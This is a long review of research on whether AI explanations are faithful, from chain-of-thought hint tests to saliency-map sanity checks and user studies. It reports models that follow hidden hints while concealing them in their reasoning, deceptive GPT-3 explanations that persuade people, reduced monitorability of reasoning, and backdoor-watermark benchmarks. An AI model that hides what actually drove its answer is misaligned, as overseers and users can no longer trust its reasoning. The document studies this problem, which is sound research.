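In the example, $\Delta$ is 10% minus 10%, or zero. For a simple hint in the question's metadata, $\Delta$ was above zero for all eleven models tested, including 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.38 for GPT-5.5. The problem therefore persists in some recent models even after the correction.

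Dhoot and colleagues also applied the test to successive versions of OLMo-3, whose developers publish models from each stage of training. The version trained on example answers followed the hint 19% of the time and concealed this in 43% of those cases. After preference training, the figures were 15% and 57%. Concealed following therefore occurred on roughly 8% of all questions before preference training and 9% after, so this stage mainly reduced the cases that the model disclosed. The transcripts are consistent with this, since the earlier version's often acknowledged that its own answer differed from the hint before switching, while the later version's tended to give a new justification for the hinted answer. Reinforcement learning then reduced following to 10% without significantly changing the share concealed. These results come from 100 questions and one family of models.

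The test also cannot assess an explanation when the hint agrees with the answer the model gives without it, because the answer would be the same whether the model copied the hint or solved the problem.

The same difficulty affects studies of opinions, because a model may already lean towards the user's side. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models about subjects such as a county vote on resettling refugees. They put a cue about the user's preference either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search. They counted a case only if the same model had taken no firm side without the cue.

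All 15 models were less likely, by 8 to 77 percentage points, to state that they were tailoring the answer when the cue came from a tool. Models also disclosed this less often when they had to infer the cue from raw emails or browsing history than when they received a direct summary.

However, the answers matched the cued preference only 43% to 58% of the time. Each question had two sides, and the researchers cued both equally often, so a model that ignored the cue and always chose the same side would match it half the time. Some of the matches that appear to show concealed influence may therefore be coincidence, despite the control.

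### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can leave out the hint and still be faithful. A language model computes many things in parallel, and a few sentences have to omit most of them. On this view, the hint test often detects incomplete explanations rather than false ones.

The evidence comes from sampling 128 responses to each question and estimating the chance that at least one of $k$ explanations mentions the hint. For the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 explanations from gemma-3-4b-it, but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. For hints in metadata or visual marks, sampling more explanations made little difference.

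The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If each explanation mentioned the hint with a probability of only 13%, the chance that at least one of 16 did so would be

$$1 - (1-0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

A reader usually sees one explanation, and would learn about the hint 13% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava also took chains of thought that didn't mention the hint and replaced them with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, which is good evidence that such reasoning can influence an answer. It may still misrepresent how the model reached that answer. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation with an intermediate value of 0.8 that led to 4. An analysis of its internal features indicated that it had started from 4 and chosen 0.8 to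 fit, so the derivation both left out the hint and presented the calculation in the wrong direction.

### Comparing a stated rule with the predictions

A more direct test is to ask a model for the rule behind its predictions and check whether the predictions follow it. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) ran this test on Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, using 20 artificial tasks. In each task, the model received 160 labelled points on a plane and had to label 40 more. Without using tools, it returned its predictions, an explanation in words and a formula for the rule.

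In one of the tasks, the points lay in a square with coordinates from −1 to 1. Apart from a little noise, a point belonged to class 1 if its coordinates differed by less than 0.5, which makes a diagonal band. Suppose a model labels the new points correctly but states that class 1 contains the points whose coordinates have the same sign. (This rule is invented for illustration.) It sounds reasonable and would be right for 81% of the square. But consider two points:

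| Point | Correct class | Class under the stated rule |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 1 | 0 |

A model that labels both points correctly cannot be following the rule it states. Across the 20 tasks, Garnelo and Czarnecki found:

| Predictions fit the data | Stated rule fits the data | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| No | No | 10 |

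The clearest evidence of unfaithful explanations comes from the four tasks where the model made good predictions but stated a bad rule. It never stated a good rule while making bad predictions. In the ten tasks where both were wrong, the rule could still have described the predictions accurately, because the study compared the rule and the predictions with the data, not with each other.

Even in the six tasks where both were right, the model may not have used its stated rule. In a separate experiment on the same kinds of tasks, its predictions agreed 91.6% of the time with a standard method that labels each point mainly by its neighbours.

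The explanation experiment used one run per task, and the researchers judged qualitatively how well the rules fit. They used the model's formulas only to draw boundaries. They could have measured the mismatch directly by applying each formula to the 40 points and counting how often it agreed with the model's predictions.

### When the task needs written reasoning

Some researchers reply that these tests are too easy to be representative. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. But it can do only a limited amount of computation before producing each token, so it may need to write down intermediate results during a long calculation. The written reasoning is then part of the computation. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025, with experiments on Google's Gemini models.

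Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment on eleven models with the hinted answer hidden in a small calculation. One hint might be $(X + D) \bmod 4$, with letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so their sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for option C. For most models, concealed following fell close to the rate expected without a hint. For GPT-5.5, $\Delta$ dropped from 0.38 to about 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but almost always showed the calculation.

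This supports the argument, but a model may also ignore such a hint because it cannot decode the hint, or because working through the hint makes the model less likely to use it. The experiment cannot separate these causes.

It is also hard to know in advance which tasks require written reasoning. One set of hints again used the remainder after division by 4, for products such as $4657 \times 3286$. Most models needed to write out their work, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained at most 12 percentage points in accuracy from doing so. The task is easier than it looks because the remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number. Models often showed their work even when they didn't need to, so necessity isn't the only reason for disclosure.

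*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that a transcript alone cannot show whether a model needed its reasoning. Someone has to change the reasoning and see what happens to the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this by taking chains of thought that had led to correct answers, corrupting one step, deleting everything after it and making the model continue. For Gemma-2-9B-IT, the results were:

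| Questions | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after corruption |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On easy mathematics, the model usually reached the right answer despite the false step, so the written steps had little influence. On harder questions, it followed the written steps more often. The steps were corrupted in different ways for the easy and harder questions, but changing a number led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task, about 16 times the rate for school mathematics.

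Jia and Mu attribute almost all of the variation they could explain to difficulty and very little to the kind of corruption. That seems too strong for the harder arithmetic task, where false statements in words, rather than changed numbers, led to wrong answers in less than a quarter of cases. They also define difficulty by the model's own accuracy. A model that is bad at a task may follow a false step because it cannot recognise the mistake, even if it did not need that step to reach its original answer.

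Whether a task requires written reasoning depends on the model, so results for one model may not hold for its successors. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had lower monitorability, meaning its reasoning was less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

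## What misleading explanations do to the people who use them

An unfaithful explanation does harm only if someone relies on it. That person may approve a network that doesn't work properly, accept a wrong answer, or get a correct answer but a false idea of why it is correct.

### Approving a broken network

In the bird-and-dog research, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with a network's predictions and heat maps. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

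One of the networks was sound. Another had learned from photographs in which the researchers had replaced the real backgrounds with scenes such as a waterfall, a canyon or a wheat field, so it could tell breeds apart by their surroundings. This is the same fault as in the network that learned sky and bamboo, whose maps correctly marked the background. A third network had learned from wrong labels. The median ratings were:

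| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants rejected the network trained on wrong labels, and another with a scrambled top layer, mostly because of their wrong predictions rather than their maps. They disagreed about the network that relied on backgrounds. Most noticed that its maps did not highlight the part of the picture they expected, but some recommended it anyway. This fault is hard to detect from predictions, because they can stay correct as long as the backgrounds match the labels.

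Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective networks from attributions. That is a little harsh, since a median of 2 is a negative rating. The maps may have made people suspicious without convincing them, but this is hard to tell because the study reports no group that saw the predictions alone. The 2022 study of unknown shortcuts included such a group, and heat maps lowered people's confidence without leading them to reject the network. Participants also knew what dogs look like, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would rely on predictions as much in an unfamiliar task.

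Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tested people with machine-learning experience on a more extreme labelling error. Participants compared two networks for detecting trains and buses. One had learned from correct labels, while the other's 1,700 positive training images all showed cars, vans or trucks instead. Participants studied 32 examples with both networks' predictions, then decided which network to deploy in three situations and which was more likely to be right about each of 12 new images.

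Without heat maps, they answered 67.8% of these questions correctly. With maps, the results were:

| Heat map | Shown with the 32 examples only | Shown with the new images too |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Artificial "oracle" map | 72.2% | 75.6% |

The researchers designed the oracle map to reveal the answer by using the same pattern of highlights for most images with the same correct answer. Even so, no map made a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. The result closest to significance was a loss from SmoothGrad maps shown throughout (p = 0.010, against a corrected threshold of 0.0083).

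But the study was very small. The percentages fit groups of about six people answering 15 questions each, and the margins of error seem to treat every answer as independent. Even on that generous assumption, the better result for the oracle map is compatible with anything from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 21, so the study is weak evidence that maps don't help.

When describing the networks, 41.7% of participants with oracle maps mentioned that one network responded to cars and other vehicles, compared with 16.7% of those without maps and 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. In a second task, participants had to predict whether blurring part of an image would change a network's answer. It helped to notice that blurring didn't change negative answers. Without maps, 83.3% of participants described this pattern, but only 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did. One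 person with Grad-CAM maps thought the main problem was the angle of the vehicle. There were very few participants, but real heat maps may have distracted people from something they could have learned from the predictions.

### Learning something false from a correct answer

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, kept the AI's answers correct and varied only the explanations. In their preregistered study, 160 participants classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. They classified six images as a pretest, then twelve with one of four kinds of help, and then another six with no help.

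GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The incorrect ones pointed to features visible in the picture but justified the answer with the characteristics of a different style. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

| Help | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
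| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While the help was available, people given incorrect explanations did 6.5 points worse than people given correct ones (p = 0.021). Some of those given incorrect explanations evidently rejected a correct answer when the explanation didn't fit it.

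The tests don't support the abstract's other claim, that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task on their own. The difference of 9.2 points afterwards was not significant (p = 0.085), and most of it already existed at the pretest. Since then, the group with correct explanations had improved by 13.7 points and the group with incorrect ones by 11.2, so the group with correct explanations must have begun nearly 7 points ahead. This initial difference may also explain part of the difference while help was available.

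When people lost the help they had been given, accuracy fell by 22.7 points among those who had received incorrect explanations with the answers and by 22.5 points among those who had received only the answers. The drop that Spitzer and colleagues emphasise in the first group therefore reflects the loss of the answers more than the false explanations.

The descriptions provide better evidence of false learning. People with incorrect explanations scored 7.8 points lower than people who saw only the answers (p = 0.046), but not significantly lower than people with correct explanations or no help. Most likely, the correct answers taught people to recognise the styles, while the false explanations somewhat confused their account of how the styles differ.

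Cabitza et al. (2024) found that misleading explanations influenced people solving logic puzzles even when the AI's advice was accurate. Morrison and colleagues found that incorrect explanations lowered accuracy in a bird-classification task, particularly among non-experts.

An explanation can also give people a false idea of how the AI itself works. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered study with 200 people and a simulated AI. Participants saw graphs of a wandering line. Each line contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) that determined the AI's answer, but random peaks and valleys of similar size made it hard to find. For one of the four groups, a heat map highlighted the right stretch of the line. For the other three, the researchers moved the highlight sideways so that only part of it covered that stretch.

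Everyone practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more and described the rule they thought it used. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Highlight in the right place | AI's answers predicted | Described the right rule | Described a wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 31 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | 25 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 37 |
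| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 33 |

(The remaining participants reported no pattern or described only the heat map.)

Predictions were significantly worse at 70% and 55% than with perfect highlights, and nobody in those two groups got more than 75% right. The results for 85% were inconclusive. A mostly correct explanation can therefore be almost useless, at least to readers with no other knowledge to rely on.

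Participants often didn't realise this. In the 70% and 55% groups, 40% and 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect highlights. Participants' ratings of the explanations were related to their own accuracy only when the highlights were perfect, and then only moderately. Asking users whether an explanation helped them is therefore least informative when the explanation is wrong.

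But most people described a wrong rule even with perfect highlights, so the difficulty of the task caused much of the false learning. Every group also had some kind of heat map, so the experiment can't show whether the misplaced highlights misled people or merely failed to help.

### Accepting a wrong answer

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is a randomised trial and the largest of the clinical studies. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. They judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Of the clinicians, 226 saw AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

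According to the summary on pslhub, a patient-safety site, a standard model's predictions, shown with explanations, raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. Predictions from deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not restore it.

The explanations of the biased models were faithful. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians knew enough medicine to see that bone density has little to do with pneumonia, but they still made more mistakes. As with the maps that highlighted backgrounds, a faithful explanation of a bad model helps only if the reader recognises it as a warning and acts on it.

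In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), about 1,200 Americans rated whether 20 news headlines and trivia statements were true, read feedback from GPT-3, and could then revise their ratings. GPT-3's deceptive explanations, which argued for the wrong verdict, were more convincing than its honest ones.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people abandoned their first choice after seeing an AI's suggestion with an explanation. With text explanations, people who had no experience with AI switched in 76.7% of cases when they were wrong and the AI was right, and in 73.3% of cases when they were right and the AI was wrong. The text persuaded them without helping them tell good suggestions from bad ones. For people with AI experience, the rates were 51.1% and 36.9%, so they were more selective but also missed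 more good suggestions. Bar charts, however, misled people with AI experience 59.0% of the time.

People also follow wrong advice that comes without an explanation. In the pilot for *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed 62.0% of incorrect recommendations when they saw no explanation, 62.5% when they saw a feature-based explanation, and 70.9% when the explanation consisted of predicted outcomes. If this is typical, most misplaced trust comes from the advice, and only some kinds of explanation add to it.

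A plausible but false explanation can make people trust the AI less. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations than when it gave none, and participants tended towards their own intuitive choices. People with firm opinions about pop songs may find it easier to disagree with an AI. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment, by contrast, misleading explanations increased trust, perhaps because they appealed to what the experts already considered legitimate.

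### When explanations help

The clearest benefit of explanations appeared in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), where people solved mazes with an AI that was sometimes wrong. In the easier versions, it was wrong on six of the thirty test questions. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route through the maze. Seeing the route made people less likely to follow wrong answers when the mazes were hard, and in an exploratory analysis it also made their decisions more accurate.

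Difficulty probably matters because it changes how much effort people save by checking an answer instead of working it out themselves. Solving a hard maze from scratch takes a long time, but anyone can trace a highlighted route and see whether it runs into a wall. In an easy maze, tracing the route saves little effort. Spitzer and colleagues similarly summarise the maze researchers' argument as saying that an effective explanation has to make the advice easier to verify.

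Heat maps of X-rays rarely let a doctor check an AI's diagnosis. A highlighted patch of lung shows the doctor where to look, but the doctor still has to decide whether it indicates pneumonia, which is most of the original task. This may be why, as *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes, explanations rarely let a person and an AI do better together than either would alone.

A reader can use a route through a maze to check an AI's answer even if the route is unfaithful, meaning that the AI found the answer some other way and drew the route afterwards. Verifiability can therefore matter more than faithfulness to someone who only needs to know whether an answer is right. But being able to verify that an answer is right wouldn't help an auditor who wants to know whether a bail model relies on race.

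Expertise gives limited protection against misleading explanations. The incorrect bird explanations hurt non-experts more than experts, but the clinicians in the JAMA trial were experts and still followed biased models. Experts also may not gain much from explanations of good models. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The 0.8-point gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant.

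Some studies that found explanations helpful could also hardly have revealed harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped, but the study included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Anything that makes people follow the advice more often will raise their accuracy in such a test, including a false but persuasive explanation.

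Explanations that address a likely mistake can teach people something. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation in an experiment with 628 people. One justified the AI's choice, as most explanations do. The other explained how the AI's choice differed from a prediction of what a person would choose. People who received the second kind became better at making decisions on their own, and were no less accurate while using the AI.

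Telling users about a model's known faults may be simpler than hoping they find them in a heat map. Cabrera et al. (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people short descriptions of the kinds of cases in which an AI tended to fail. This raised the accuracy of people working with the AI, mainly because they relied on it more in all the other cases, where it was more dependable. The researchers hadn't expected this, and participants corrected the described failures only inconsistently. But people can only describe faults they have discovered, so this would not have helped with a shortcut that nobody knew about.

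## Checks that detect explanation errors

Most checks on explanations test the explanation method rather than the labels or the training objective. They compare an explanation with one from a scrambled network, with the network's output after someone removes features, with an answer that researchers planted, or with another run of the same method.

### Randomisation tests

Destroying what a network has learned should change any explanation of the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents two tests based on this idea.

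The weight test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output towards the input, and compares the new map with the original after each step. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. The label test shuffles all the training labels, trains a new network until it has memorised them, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. In the experiments, the networks trained on shuffled labels fitted more than 95% of those labels but did no better than chance on new images.

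Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the tests that randomise layers and labels, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Maps from methods that fail cannot help anyone debug a network. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at each layer as it works backwards, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. On Inception v3, both produced almost the same map for an image of a bird no matter how many layers were random. In the label test, guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit for a network that had only memorised random labels.

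Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, yet its output for a photo of a bird looks much like a guided backpropagation map. Someone who sees the bird's outline in the map may assume that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

A tiny network shows where the edges can come from. It slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Away from the border, the gradient of its output $l$ at pixel $(i,j)$ is essentially

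$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\; w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions with a positive result and 0 elsewhere. In an area of uniform brightness, all the neighbouring positions are in the same state, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, some are on and others off, and the gradient changes. The map therefore shows edges even if the filter is random.

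### How the verdict depends on the measure and the task

Integrated gradients passed or failed depending on how the researchers measured similarity. When they ranked the pixels by signed score, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but it stayed high when they ignored the signs, and the bird was still visible. Grad-CAM also looks worse when measured by SSIM, an index of local visual similarity, because its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two failing methods.

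A simple calculation shows how much the type of image can matter. Integrated gradients with a black baseline multiply each pixel's brightness by an averaged gradient, so black pixels always score zero. Suppose that a fraction $b$ of an image is black and the rest is white, and that two networks have completely unrelated averaged gradients. The signed rank correlation between their maps is zero on average, but the correlation between the absolute scores is

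$$\frac{3b}{3b+(1-b)^2}$$

The similarity between absolute scores is 0.98 for an image that is 80% black, such as a typical handwritten digit, and zero for an image without any black pixels. A tester who compares absolute scores would conclude from digits that the method ignores the network, but might not conclude this from bright photographs. The similarity isn't a mistake, because a black pixel doesn't differ from the baseline and can't have contributed to the change in output.

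It is also hard to say how much a map should change. If only the top layer is random, the network still computes all its learned features and the output is a random mixture of them, so a faithful map may well keep the outline of the bird. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) object more generally that scrambling weights or labels changes the function being explained. A difference between two maps may then come from the network, the method, or both.

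A later variant scrambles only some of the labels. DFKI, a German research centre for AI, credits it to Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues (2020) and states that a good method should give low similarity. That expectation is doubtful because, as derived earlier, random flips of fewer than half the labels need not change the pattern of a gradient map, so a faithful method could fail this test. Shuffling all the labels avoids the problem.

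Passing both tests is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate, because a method that returned fresh random noise every time would pass them perfectly. Gradient maps of single logits also pass, although a term shared by all the logits can fill them with patterns that have no effect on the prediction. A clear failure is more useful, because if a map is nearly identical for trained and fully random weights by several measures, and not merely because much of the image is black, it isn't showing what the network learned.

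### Removing features

A removal test deletes the features with the highest scores, usually a few at a time, and records how quickly the output falls. If random deletion lowers the output just as much, the ranking was probably poor. The test takes little compute because it only needs the trained network.

Deleting pixels leaves grey holes in the photograph, so, like LIME's altered copies, it doesn't resemble the training data. The network may lose confidence in "bird" even if the holes cover unimportant pixels. Comparing the result with random deletion helps only partly, because the shape of the holes also matters. Gradient maps tend to produce scattered specks and Grad-CAM compact patches, and a network could be more sensitive to one than the other. Wang and Wang showed in 2024 that one can search directly for the deletion order that changes the prediction most. That order would get an excellent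 score without describing how the network normally works.

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019. It deletes the pixels that an attribution method scores highest from every image in the dataset, retrains the network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the network was retrained on images with missing pixels, a large fall in accuracy should mean that the deleted pixels contained the useful information, not that the altered images were unfamiliar. Many popular attribution methods did no better than random deletion.

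*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that the fault lies mostly in the test. ROAR requires an explanation to identify all the information in the data that could be used for the task, but an explanation only describes what one network uses. If a network recognises birds by their beaks and ignores their feet, removing everything a perfect explanation identifies still leaves the feet, which the retrained network can learn to use.

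Features with negative scores make this worse. Suppose that beaks and wings change the logits as follows:

| Feature | Bird | Airplane | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wings | +1 | +3 | 0 |

The network gives a bird with a beak and wings a probability of 0.88 for "bird". Hiding the wings raises this to 0.96, because wings support "airplane" more than "bird". An attribution computed from the probability will therefore give the wings a negative score, even though they raise the bird logit. ROAR deletes the features with the highest scores first, so it removes the beaks from bird pictures and leaves the wings. In airplane pictures, the wings have a positive score, so ROAR removes them. Wings now occur only in bird pictures, and the retrained network can use them to recognise birds more reliably than before. Cai and colleagues call this the sign issue and prove a general version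 of it.

One proposed check keeps the highest-scored pixels, deletes the rest and retrains the network. Good explanations should lead to high accuracy because they keep the informative parts of the image, for example a bird's beak or an airplane's wings. One version retrains only the last layer, which saves time and keeps the test closer to the original network. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the usual training time, it is about 100 times as fast as full retraining.

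Cai and colleagues first reproduced the ROAR result, in which gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random deletion when 90% of the pixels were deleted. They then retrained the last layer after keeping only the highest-scored pixels and, separately, after deleting the pixels with the largest absolute scores. The numbers below combine the results of these two tests. Higher is better, and a random ranking should score about zero.

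| Network and images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| EfficientNet, STL-10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

The researchers take the success of integrated gradients on the small networks as a sign that the new tests work, since theory led them to expect it, but this reasoning is somewhat circular. The test also suits the method because it deletes pixels by setting them to the same baseline value that integrated gradients use. On digits, integrated gradients give black pixels a score of zero, so all the kept pixels are on the digit. The plain gradient can be large at a black pixel, but keeping that pixel makes no difference because deleting it would also leave it black.

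The poor result on the Swin transformer is more informative because it was unexpected. Cai and colleagues suggest that interactions may be part of the cause. They give the example of $(x_1-x_2)^2$, which is the same as XOR when each input is 0 or 1. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the contributions cancel as they did for Shapley values, and integrated gradients assign zero to both inputs. Adding noise along the path avoids the cancellation, and a smoothed version of the method scored about 30 on both ImageNet networks.

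Tests that keep pixels can also mislead, because the position of the kept pixels can reveal the class. For example, a method could keep the top left corner of every picture it classified as a bird and the bottom right corner of every other picture. A retrained network could then classify the pictures from the position of the remaining pixels, whatever they contained. Retraining only the last layer makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. Deleting pixels can leak information in a similar way, since the deleted region can have the shape of a bird.

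Even an ideal removal test checks only what the network depends on, so it can't identify a suppressor variable, as the pixel-flipping example showed.

### Planting the answer

The checks so far are for cases where the correct explanation is unknown. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the data or the network so that they know which features matter.

Yang and colleagues do this with backdoors. They add a watermark to some training images and change the labels of those images to a target class, so that the network learns to predict that class whenever it sees the watermark. Testing an attribution method then takes four steps:

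1. Take a clean test image and a copy with the watermark, which the network assigns to the target class.
2. Ask the method to explain that prediction.
3. Replace the highest-scored pixels in the copy with the same pixels from the clean image.
4. Check how much of the watermark those pixels covered, and whether the network returns to the correct class.

The last step partly avoids the problem of unnatural inputs, because the repaired image mixes two images the network can already handle.

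One study tested how well nine explanation methods locate watermarks in three image collections. Gradient-based methods and relatives of integrated gradients generally did better than Grad-CAM and a similar method, both of which produce maps too coarse to follow a fine pattern. Gradient-based methods were best on CIFAR-10, and relatives of integrated gradients were best on traffic signs. Making the watermark more visible did not make it easier for the methods to locate.

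The results also depended on settings that papers often leave out. Plain gradients always did better with absolute scores. Grad-CAM did better when applied to probabilities, and integrated gradients did better when applied to logits. For the final comparison, Yang and colleagues used the settings that had suited each family on the same benchmark, so the ranking may differ with default settings. They didn't test LIME or SHAP.

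The planted answer may also be too broad. The watermark must have caused the change in prediction, because it is the only difference between the two images, but the network may respond to only one corner of it. A faithful map that marked this corner would then lose points for missing the rest. An edge detector, by contrast, could score well on a visible watermark without using the network at all. Running the same images through a network without the backdoor would reveal this, as a similar comparison did for hospital tags in the 2022 study of unknown shortcuts.

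Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, come close to that control. They add a feature only at test time, after training has finished, and make it follow the network's own output:

$$\tilde{x} = \psi\, M(x) + \varepsilon$$

where $M(x)$ is the output, $\psi$ sets the strength of the relationship and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. For one image task, they put a bright pixel in the top left corner of the images in one class. Training gave the network no reason to use that pixel, but several methods shifted their scores towards it.

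When explanation methods credit the bright corner pixel, Tan and colleagues conclude that the methods work backwards from the output to a reason. It seems more likely that the network did respond to the pixel, perhaps because it had never seen anything so bright in that corner. If the output didn't respond to a feature, the feature's gradient, its integrated gradients and the effect of hiding it would all be exactly zero, however closely the feature followed the output. The tester should therefore also hide the pixel and see whether the prediction changes.

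*ChaosMining* (2024) tests explanations on data where the relevant inputs are known in advance. In its simplest task, a network learns a formula with one to ten inputs while also receiving 100 columns of noise. An explanation's score is the share of the relevant inputs that appear among its highest-ranked inputs. In the image task, a CIFAR-10 picture covers 2% of a background of noise or flowers, and only that picture determines the label.

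The plain gradient beat integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and feature ablation in almost every test, which is nearly the reverse of the ranking that Cai and colleagues found. An example with two inputs shows how both can be right. Suppose a network has learned

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 0.1x_2$$

where $x_1$ is the relevant input and the small weight on $x_2$ is left over from noise. For one example, $x_1$ is 0.01 and $x_2$ is 0.9. The gradients are 3 and 0.1, so the gradient ranks the relevant input first. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero are 0.03 and 0.09, so they rank the noise first. If someone sets each input to zero in turn, the output changes by 0.03 and 0.09, exactly as integrated gradients predict. A benchmark that looks for the inputs in the formula will favour the gradient, and one that deletes inputs will favour integrated gradients. *ChaosMining* itself found integrated gradients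 better at estimating the exact size of the attributions.

All the methods scored higher when the network was more accurate. This is expected, because the score compares the explanation with the formula and not with the network. If a poorly trained network uses some of the noise, a faithful explanation has to include it and will lose points. Fewer noise columns and less label noise made the networks more accurate. A low score can therefore mean that the data were bad, the network learned badly, or the explanation was wrong.

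### Do planted answers carry over?

None of these benchmarks shows that its ranking holds for ordinary networks. A planted feature is usually strong and confined to one place, while a normal classifier may combine many weak, overlapping clues. *ChaosMining* lists the lack of such combinations among its limitations. The inputs in its formula task are also independent of each other, so the task has no suppressor variables.

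The paper's test on real data gives a small reason to doubt that its synthetic results carry over. It used the four methods to choose among 369 features for predicting customer satisfaction, and reports that ablation, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT consistently outperformed older statistical models. It doesn't list the plain gradient, which had won most of the synthetic tests. The experiments on hidden habits in language models give a stronger reason for doubt, because the same habit was easy or hard to find depending on how researchers had trained it into the model.

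Planted answers are therefore more useful for rejecting a method than for approving one. A method that misses a strong, isolated feature is unlikely to find a subtle one. It also helps to plant something similar to the suspected fault, because in the 2022 study, success with tags did not carry over to blur.

### Repeating the explanation

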